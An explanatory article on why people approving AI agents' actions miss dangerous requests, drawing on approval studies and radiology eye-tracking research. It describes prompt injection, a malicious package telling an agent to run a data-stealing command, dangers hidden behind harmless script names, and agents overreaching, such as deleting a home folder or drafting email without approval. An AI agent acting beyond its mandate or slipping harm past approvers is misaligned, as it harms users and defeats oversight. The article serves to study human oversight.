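# Why human approvers miss buried danger in AI agent action requests

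## What does a person approving an AI agent's actions see and decide?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out what the model proposes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems in which a language model calls and executes external tools. A tool is an ordinary program, such as one that reads files, sends email, or runs commands on the user's computer. The model produces only text. When that text is a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. One instruction from a user can lead to a long series of tool calls.

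An AI agent may take a harmful action because it misunderstands the task or because it follows hostile instructions that someone planted in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection. Many products therefore use per-action approval, in which the agent pauses before an action and runs it only if a person allows it. The person sees a permission prompt, a message that shows the proposed action and asks them to allow or deny it. Most prompts are for harmless actions, and approval adds safety only if the person denies the rare harmful one.

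Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval, which they call runtime approval, in 15 of them. Only limits on which files, tools and networks an agent can reach were more common, appearing in 16. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and counted any product that ships the mechanism, so their figure doesn't show how many actions a person actually reviews. That number has probably dropped since. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions of its coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions instead of the person. Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a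 permission mode*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its coding agent Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual permissions as the default for agents in the code editor VS Code.

### One approval, step by step

Some products ask for approval before every command, while others ask only when a command would reach outside a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer) or matches a list of dangerous patterns. Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before editing anything outside that folder or using the network. VS Code runs common read-only commands automatically but requires approval for `rm`, which deletes files.

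For example, suppose Claude Code is in manual mode and the model proposes to run a project's tests. The model produces a call to the Bash tool (Bash is a shell, a program that runs typed commands) with the command `npm test` as input. Claude Code, the software around the model, checks the command against the user's saved rules and a built-in set of read-only commands. If neither determines whether the command can run, a permission prompt appears. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the title "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to the automated reviewer; and no.

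"Yes" runs the command at once. "No" stops the agent unless the user has typed a reason, in which case the agent reads it and keeps working. A user can also attach a comment to "yes", but Claude Code delivers it only after the action has run, so "fine, but leave the other folder alone" would arrive too late. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions in the same project, and later commands that fit the rule run without a prompt.

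Other actions happen without the person's approval in less visible ways. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on user approval at least some of the time. One of the four, the Claude chatbot, created an email draft without asking even though the permission for it was set to "Needs approval". The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, gave users no chance to approve or deny what it did in its remote browser.

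When a prompt appears, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells the user to review the tool's inputs and the command, file or destination it will act on, and then to choose Allow Once or Skip. In practice, people often review requests less carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check the named file, and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). These answers are self-reported, and "carefully" is the flattering one, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

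### A routine command with one bad item

An invented example shows what such a reader is up against. A developer asks an agent to clear out a web shop's old build files and make a fresh build. After half an hour of uneventful work, the agent asks permission to run this:

```
cd ~/work/shop && npm ci && npm run lint && npm test && rm -rf dist coverage .cache ../photos && npm run build && ls -lh dist
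```

The sign `&&` joins commands and means "if that worked, go on to the next".

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `cd ~/work/shop` | Moves into the project folder; `~` stands for the user's home folder |
| `npm ci` | Reinstalls the outside code packages that the project depends on |
| `npm run lint` | Runs the project's style checker |
| `npm test` | Runs the project's tests |
| `rm -rf` | Deletes whatever follows, including folders and everything in them (`r`), without asking for confirmation (`f`) |
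| `dist coverage .cache` | Three folders of generated files, which the next build and test run will recreate |
| `../photos` | A folder outside the project: `..` means "one level up", so this is `~/work/photos` |
| `npm run build` | Makes the fresh build |
| `ls -lh dist` | Lists the new files with their sizes |

The photo folder holds the shop's original product pictures, and `rm` does not move files to a recycle bin. Nine of the command's 125 characters cause all the damage. The rest of the command does what the developer asked, including deleting three other folders, so the approver is not surprised to see `rm`.

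Real agents have made this kind of mistake. In December 2025, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) posted the command Claude Code had used to delete most of the files on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like unneeded project folders, but the last is the user's entire home folder.

Being asked for approval would give the developer little warning either. VS Code requires approval for `rm` whatever it deletes. Codex keeps the network off by default, and `npm ci` normally downloads packages, so the command would need approval there even without `../photos`.

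### Plain, surrounded and absent danger

The same deletion can reach an approver in three forms. The prompt may show `rm -rf ../photos` on a line of its own, where the danger is plain. The long command shows the deletion just as exactly, but routine material surrounds it. In the third form, the text may not contain the deletion at all. If somebody has added a line that deletes the photo folder to a project script named `clean`, the prompt shows only `npm run clean`. Here, "buried danger" refers to the second and third forms, in which a harmful element is easy to overlook because harmless material surrounds it or because the text shown does not reveal it.

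Ordinary commands can be dangerous in ways their text doesn't show. According to Anthropic's documentation, running git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, in a new folder can execute that folder's hooks, which are scripts that git starts automatically. Claude Code therefore asks for approval when a command changes folder and then runs git, even if both parts only read data. The approver sees two harmless-looking commands and has to know about hooks to understand why Claude Code is asking. Similarly, a short link can redirect to any web address, and `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes whichever folder the variable `DIR` refers to when the command runs.

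An approver can find `../photos` in the long command by reading all of it slowly, but to learn what `npm run clean` does, they have to open the script. Otherwise they can only refuse on suspicion. An automated reviewer that works from similar text has a similar limit. Anthropic's receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. A reviewer's catch rate (the share of dangerous requests it stops) therefore depends heavily on which kind of danger the requests contain, and a rate measured on plainly dangerous commands is a poor guide to the rate on other dangerous requests.

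### What a catch requires

Before a person can stop the long command for the right reason, five things have to happen in order. The prompt must show `../photos`. The person must look at it. They must recognise it, which takes knowing that `..` leads out of the project and that the photos are not build output. They must judge it serious enough to interrupt the work, and not assume, say, that the folder holds copies. And they must then refuse, when "yes" has been the right answer all morning. The chance of a catch is the product of the chances of each step, given the one before:

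P(catch) = P(shown) × P(looked at | shown) × P(recognised | looked at) × P(judged serious | recognised) × P(refused | judged serious)

If five steps each succeed nine times in ten, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With `npm run clean`, the first step has no chance of succeeding, so the overall chance is zero however well the other steps go. Fixing one step can also help less than expected if another still fails. Printing `../photos` in red makes people look at it, but does not help a person who does not know what the two dots mean.

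Practitioners' stated caution about deletion applies at the fourth step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 67.3% said the same of requests that do not fit the task. Approvers cannot apply either rule to a folder name they have not noticed. Noticing is not enough either, as one interviewee described approving an action with one thing in mind and the agent doing another. A log of approvals would show no difference between that approval and one from someone who never read the line.

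### Counting catches and false alarms

People also refuse requests for no good reason, and any count has to include those refusals. Take an invented person who answers 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous:

| | Person refuses | Person allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 6 catches | 4 misses | 10 |
| Safe requests | 20 false alarms | 970 correct approvals | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

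If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the prevalence of danger is 1%. A person who refuses 6 of those 10 has a catch rate of 60%. If the same person also refuses 20 of the 990 safe requests, their false-alarm rate is about 2%. Yet more than three quarters of their 26 refusals are mistakes, because safe requests far outnumber dangerous ones.

The person in the table approves 97.4% of all requests, close to the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. Someone who refused 26 requests at random would have the same approval rate as the person in the table and would stop only about one in forty dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous, for instance by planting them. When Anthropic did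 this, paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous requests.

Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. In the outline that *Beyond detection rate* gives, each case presents an observer with some amount of evidence on a single scale. Dangerous cases tend to yield more evidence than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a criterion, the amount of evidence needed before calling a case dangerous. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average dangerous case and the average safe case, in units of the spread around each. *Mistaking imagination for reality* gives the usual formulas, with H for the catch rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

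d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes roughly −2. For the person in the table, z(H) is 0.25 and z(FA) is −2.05, so d′ is 2.3 and the criterion c is 0.9. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "safe", and so towards approving. The person who refuses at random has a d′ of zero.

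With d′ fixed at 2.3, the person could catch nine of the ten dangerous requests by refusing on less evidence, but false alarms would rise from 20 to about 150. A warning that only makes people more ready to refuse has this effect. A prompt that makes dangerous requests easier to tell from routine ones raises d′, so the person can catch more of them with the same number of false alarms. Prevalence also matters, because people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare.

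### Why radiology and baggage screening are informative

That last finding comes from fields that have studied rare targets for much longer than anyone has studied agents. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the airport screener's task as a visual search followed by a decision, all within seconds, on whether a bag is harmless or may contain a prohibited item. An approver similarly judges one item after another, nearly all of them harmless, with two possible answers and little time, and a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that experts in the clinic or at the airport get partial feedback at best. A developer who approves a harmful command may also not learn of the harm for weeks.

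An approver also usually has nobody to pass a suspicious request to, whereas a baggage screener sends a suspicious bag to a second search. Screening is the screener's whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is doing something else. A screener can recognize a knife on an X-ray by its shape, but the path `../photos` looks normal and is dangerous only because of what the folder holds and what the developer asked for.

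## How often do approvers stop a dangerous request?

Catch rates vary widely between tests. In the test closest to ordinary coding work, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, people stopped about one in seven planted commands. In other tests, where people knew their job was to judge requests, they stopped between 45% and about two thirds of the dangerous ones.

### Anthropic's planted commands

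Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

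The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With a sample this large, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to be about the test's design.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Repetition may well make people less careful, but these two figures aren't enough to show it. Only testers with long sessions reached a fiftieth prompt, and they may have been different from the start, for instance by clicking faster. To rule that out, a researcher would have to compare early and late commands among people whose sessions were equally long.

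Anthropic also counted the disagreements. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both auto mode and the human tester allowed it, together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so the people added about half a percentage point. The testers stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with about 16 expected if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that got past auto mode probably also looked less alarming to people. The 89.6% would hold only if people were just as careful when they knew a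 machine had already checked the command, which is doubtful.

### Doubts about the 13.6%

The planted command replaced the prompt's routine text rather than being buried in it, and Anthropic describes it as clearly dangerous. It therefore resembles `rm -rf ../photos` on its own line more than the long build command with the same deletion in the middle. Because the prompt showed the danger, the testers who approved it failed at a later step, such as looking at the command or recognising the danger. Burying the command would have made both of those harder without making any other step easier, so the same testers would probably have caught less than 13.6% of buried dangers.

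The testers, however, had little reason to care. A tester might correctly reason that a destructive command could destroy nothing of value in an environment built for a study, and that approving it was the quickest way to finish. People would probably look harder if their own photographs or customer database were at risk. Being evaluated may have made the testers more careful in general, but as far as they knew, the study was about coding.

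It is also unclear how well they could read commands. The article's text calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Willison quoted the next day, calls them "paid developers". A professional software tester may not know what a shell command does.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts (their false-alarm rate), so nobody can calculate their sensitivity, d′. If they refused 3% of safe prompts, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, then d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88, or about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. With the 5% catch rate after 50 prompts, d′ would be about 0.2, hardly better than chance. The 3% comes from different people doing different work, and a small change in it would change both values a good deal.

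Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that an earlier version of auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of a second set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Such cases are hard to collect, and with only 52 of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them when the agent asked, so people at work do stop some dangerous actions. But a set collected this way can't be used to estimate how many they approve.

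Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it decided both which commands counted as clearly dangerous and what auto mode should block. Willison agreed with the article that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode had still let 11% of the commands through. He also described a less visible attack, in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. That command downloads and runs a second package, which steals the user's data. Because the study used clearly dangerous commands, it doesn't show how often a person or auto mode would stop this kind of attack.

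The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these doubts to explain easily. But the 13.6% catch rate comes from people who had little at stake and weren't expecting danger, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for human approvers in general.

### When people are looking for danger

People usually recognise an obviously destructive command when they are looking for one. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) published data on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players allow or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players knew that the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. They caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. The catch rate for Anthropic's testers was 13.6%.

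Much of the difference may come from players being more willing to refuse. They also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A developer who refused harmless deletions that often would catch many harmful ones too, but would get very little done. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

The players did much worse when the danger was less obvious. They missed 35% of the commands that read files outside the agent's business, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The name sounds harmless, but the script sends a report to an outside server. The full script was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Across the three threats of this kind, players missed 52.5%,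 compared with 28.4% of the other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code. The players were volunteers in a game with penalties and a countdown, so the comparisons between commands are more useful than the overall rate. They suggest that hiding an attack behind a familiar script name can nearly double its chance of approval.

A smaller study includes the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four permission prompt designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, refused 54 of 120 harmful requests (45%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

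Many of the harmful requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in a conventional prompt reveals the problem. This kind of buried danger, where the harm is not in the text shown, makes 45% look respectable. But on average, half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may behave differently.

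### What a 97% approval rate can show

Real users refuse far less often than any of these volunteers. The 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users does not by itself prove that they click by reflex, and Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rarer danger is, the less such a rate reveals about catches. With p for the prevalence of dangerous requests, H for the catch rate and FA for the false-alarm rate,

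approval rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − FA)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous request and refuses 2.9% of safe ones approves 97.0% of requests. A reviewer who stops no dangerous requests and refuses 3% of safe ones also approves 97.0%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. When danger is this rare, the share of dangerous requests a reviewer stops barely affects the approval rate, which mainly reflects how often people refuse safe requests.

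Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March and repeated it in May in *How we contain Claude across products*. By August the rate was 97%, so the share of refusals had more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The May article also reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. An approval rate doesn't capture this different way of supervising, although interrupting is no help against a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

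Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans that they reject. A plan is the agent's proposal for how to do a whole task, made before it starts. The contrast shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. But the two rates would differ widely even if people read plans and commands with equal care, because a developer can reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach or leaving something out, and seldom has any such reason to refuse a command like `npm test`.

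Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to review commands one at a time. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice permit almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had ever switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. When a rule lets a dangerous command through, the user has no chance to catch it, and the command isn't counted in the 97% because no prompt appears.

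### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and there was a gap at every severity level.

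This evidence comes from people who had something to lose, unlike the testers in the paid study. It shows that serious unrequested harm occurred in sessions under manual approval. The comparison between the two modes is much weaker because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Whether anything like this happened depends on what triggers a flag in each mode.

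Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time, and those who chose it may have worked on different tasks. The grading model had to infer what each user wanted, which is often the hardest part. A manually approved session can also contain harm from a command that one of the user's own rules allowed without a prompt.

According to Anthropic, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested". Two of those measures involved no human approvers, so they don't show how well people review requests. In one, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the other, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even with permission checks off,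 only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so auto mode had little left to stop. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Everyday requests in plain language

Most people who will supervise agents are not programmers. In an independently funded study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Yan recruited them online and paid them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. They all supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, such as booking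 a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in a plain sentence and hid the tool's technical name behind an icon.

The participants worked under three arrangements. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model had sorted the actions in advance for 44 people. It let eight run and passed ten, including all seven that overreached, to each person. In the third, 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, which the assistant then followed.

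With per-action approval, people blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead. The second figure implies a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, so

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) = 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8

and the criterion c is about 0.7, a lean towards approving. This d′ pools people and actions that differed a lot, so it is only a rough summary. One action in particular pulls it down, as the approval rates show:

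| Overreaching action | Per-action approval | Model sorts first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
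| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

(The last column counts only the actions that a participant's rules sent to a prompt.)

Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport. Nobody had asked for the call, but it is hard to see it as a danger, and many participants may have been glad of it. Excluding the call, per-action approval blocked 68% of the overreach, and d′ rises to about 2. The timesheet is more worrying. Of 34 people, 12 let the assistant permanently delete a work record, which the task did not call for, even though the prompt described the deletion in ordinary words with no surrounding text to hide it. Since the day was simulated and the timesheet wasn't theirs, some of the 12 would no doubt have been more careful with a record of their own.

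The model's sorting cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but didn't improve the decisions. People in the group with sorting blocked 53.9% of the overreach and completed 96.9% of the required actions. They blocked slightly less overreach than people who judged all 18 actions, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

### Why standing rules did worse

Participants with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with the model's sorting. The second difference was not statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

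The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, the participant chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Each of the 35 people in this group faced seven overreaching actions, 245 in total. The rules blocked 31 of these, allowed 15, and prompted the participant about the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those 199.

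The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of them (90%) with a person's explicit approval. If these participants had approved prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 80 of the 199. Adding the 15 actions that ran automatically makes 95 of 245, or 39%, about the same as under per-action approval. The rules themselves therefore did no harm on balance, and the group did worse because its members approved more often when asked.

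Yan's data can't explain why this group did worse. The group still did worse when automatic blocks were counted in its favour, so the cause isn't simply that the strictest people had ruled actions out beforehand and never saw a prompt. Late recruitment doesn't explain it either. Yan added participants to this group alone after random assignment had finished, but the shortfall against per-action approval was even larger, at 25 points, among those recruited before then. Perhaps people who have just set limits for an assistant assume that whatever reaches them is within those limits. They didn't feel that they had lost control, as participants in all three groups rated their control highly.

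When prompted, people also agreed to things they had rejected shortly before. All participants had answered questions about similar examples before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group received a prompt because they had set the rule for that kind of action to "ask", even though they had answered "never" to the matching example. They approved 24 of the 56. No required action used private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required work, yet only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. They couldn't know this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open must have seemed the cautious option.

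### Two catch rates that do not compare

It is tempting to set Yan's 59.6% beside Anthropic's 13.6% and conclude that plain language, or a lack of programming experience, makes people four times as good at this. The two studies differ in too many ways at once:

| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Their task | A coding study in which prompts appeared | Supervising an assistant |
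| Harmful share | One prompt per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 7 of 18 |
| Text to judge | A command | A plain sentence |
| What counted as a catch | Refusing a clearly dangerous command | Refusing an action the task did not call for |
| Safe requests refused | Not given | 5.9% |

Most of these differences would make harmful requests easier to catch in Yan's study. The participants had no other work to do, read ordinary English, and saw harmful requests often enough to expect more. People miss more targets when the targets are rare. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", while Anthropic's testers did not know that their approvals mattered. But the type of harm would make Yan's requests harder to catch. A $12 insurance policy does little harm, and a sensible person might approve it on purpose, whereas nobody would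 knowingly approve a command that wipes a disk.

The studies also count every approval of a harmful request the same way, whether the tester clicked "yes" without reading the command or read all of it and saw nothing wrong. A remedy for the first mistake might not help with the second.

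## How can someone look at a danger and still miss it?

When someone approves a command that deletes a folder, the click doesn't show whether they looked at the folder's name. Radiology researchers face the same problem with missed tumours, so since at least the 1970s they have recorded readers' eye movements to find out where the reading went wrong. In the best-known of these studies, readers had looked at about 70% of the growths they failed to report.

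### Why people have to search

People can read only a small area around the point where their eyes rest, even though they feel that they see the whole page at once. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, call this area the useful field of view. Outside it, vision is less sharp and neighbouring shapes interfere with one another, so a letter that is easy to read alone becomes hard to make out between two others. Attention also limits what people notice. Wu and Wolfe show a clock face with one number out of sequence. Someone looking at the centre can read any number they attend to, but a glance of a quarter to a third of a second is often too short to find the wrong one, because they have to check the numbers one or a few at a time.

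People therefore search, moving their eyes about four times a second, and their expectations guide where they look. A radiologist looking for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) focuses on small, round, white spots. Experts also learn where not to look, just as someone who knows a kitchen doesn't check the floor for the pepper grinder. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but that part contained 75% of the nodules.

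A developer who skims `npm test` and slows down at `rm` is using the same kind of shortcut. It usually saves time at little risk. In the long build command, though, the first thing after `rm -rf` is `dist`, which the developer expects to delete.

People are also bad at remembering where they have looked. In an experiment by Võ and colleagues, which Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for their eyes to rest on about 12 places. They then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no better than people's guesses about where somebody else would have looked. The practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read requests carefully may have been sincere but wrong about how much they had read.

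### Search, recognition and decision errors

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the misses by how long the eyes had stayed near the nodule. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, "near" meant within 2.8 degrees of visual angle, and 600 milliseconds separated a brief look from a long one. The last column below applies the same categories to the build command.

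| Kind of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses | The same miss with `../photos` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never came near the nodule | 30% | The approver's eyes jump from `rm -rf dist` to `npm run build` |
| Recognition error | Stayed near it for less than 600 ms | 25% | The approver glances at `../photos` and takes it for one more generated folder |
| Decision error | Stayed near it for longer | 45% | The approver sees that the folder is outside the project and assumes it holds copies |

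These errors correspond to three of the steps in catching a danger: looking at it, recognising it and judging it serious. They don't cover `npm run clean`, because the prompt doesn't show the deletion. They also misclassify an approver who knows the command is harmful but clicks "yes" out of habit. An eye tracker would record a long look, so the miss would be classed as a decision error even though the person judged the command correctly.

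*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so the single 600-millisecond cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group. Half a second may be enough to recognise an obvious mass but not a faint one. A reader may also look at a spot for a long time without recognising what it is.

Even so, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports data in which readers had looked at 65% of missed nodules for over a second. A one-second cut-off would still count most of those misses as decision errors. The review also reports a 16% improvement when readers looked again with feedback on where their eyes had lingered.

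The share of each error also changes with the task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the three errors as about equally common in older studies of flat images, and suggests that search errors may be more common in scans made up of many slices. These scans contain more to search, but each finding is clearer. However, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of simulated flights through the colon in which readers made mostly recognition errors and almost no search errors. We therefore can't use the 30/25/45 split to estimate how approvers' misses divide among the three errors.

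Most players in Wauters's game recognised obviously destructive commands when they were looking for danger. The 910 Anthropic testers who approved such a command therefore probably did so mainly because they didn't read it, or read it and didn't care, rather than because they failed to recognise the danger.

An eye-tracking study of approvers would need a stricter definition of "near" than 2.8 degrees. On a screen 60 centimetres away, that is about three centimetres, or roughly 13 characters of code at a common font size. An approver who looked only at `.cache` would count as having looked at `../photos` too.

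### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) showed that people can search images carefully and still miss something large in them. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of CT images, each a stack of X-ray slices through the body that the reader scrolls through. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that spanned five slices. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, give its size as 48 times that of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla, and neither did any of 25 people without medical training.

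People who weren't searching for nodules saw the gorilla easily. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists who missed it spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices that contained it and looked at the gorilla itself for an average of 329 milliseconds. They conclude that most of the misses were recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for something small, round and white, which guided their attention away from something big, irregular and black. Hults and colleagues say only that more than half of those who missed the gorilla looked directly at it, so several of the 20 may have made search errors instead.

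Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. The study tested only 24 radiologists, with one gorilla each, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. In a larger online survey, De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees (4.9%) mentioned it. But the survey just asked for comments on the case, so some people may have seen the gorilla and not reported it.

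But a gorilla is a poor stand-in for a harmful command. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) concede in *How did I miss that?* that no radiologist is looking for a gorilla, whereas an approver knows that some commands are harmful and is supposed to look out for them. A study by Williams and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues also review, is a better comparison. In that study, 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 33 (66%) didn't report the mass and 15 (30%) didn't report the lymph nodes.

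Radiologists are expected to report such abnormalities. The breast mass may have been the harder of the two to notice because it lay outside the chest wall, where nobody looks for lung nodules. Similarly, a developer checking whether a command runs the build they asked for has little reason to inspect the fourth folder in a list of build output.

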